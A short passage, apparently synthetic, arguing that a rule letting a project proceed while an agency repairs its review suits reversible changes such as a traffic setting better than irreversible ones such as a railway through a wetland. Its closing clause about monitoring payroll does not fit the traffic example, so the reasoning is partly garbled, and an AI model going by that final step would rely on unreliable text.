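Letting a project proceed while an agency repairs its review is a poor rule for a railway through a wetland, because a court can't restore the wetland afterward. Many software changes are reversible, so the rule is more reasonable for a traffic setting that an operator can change back in seconds, as long as someone monitors payroll in the meantime.
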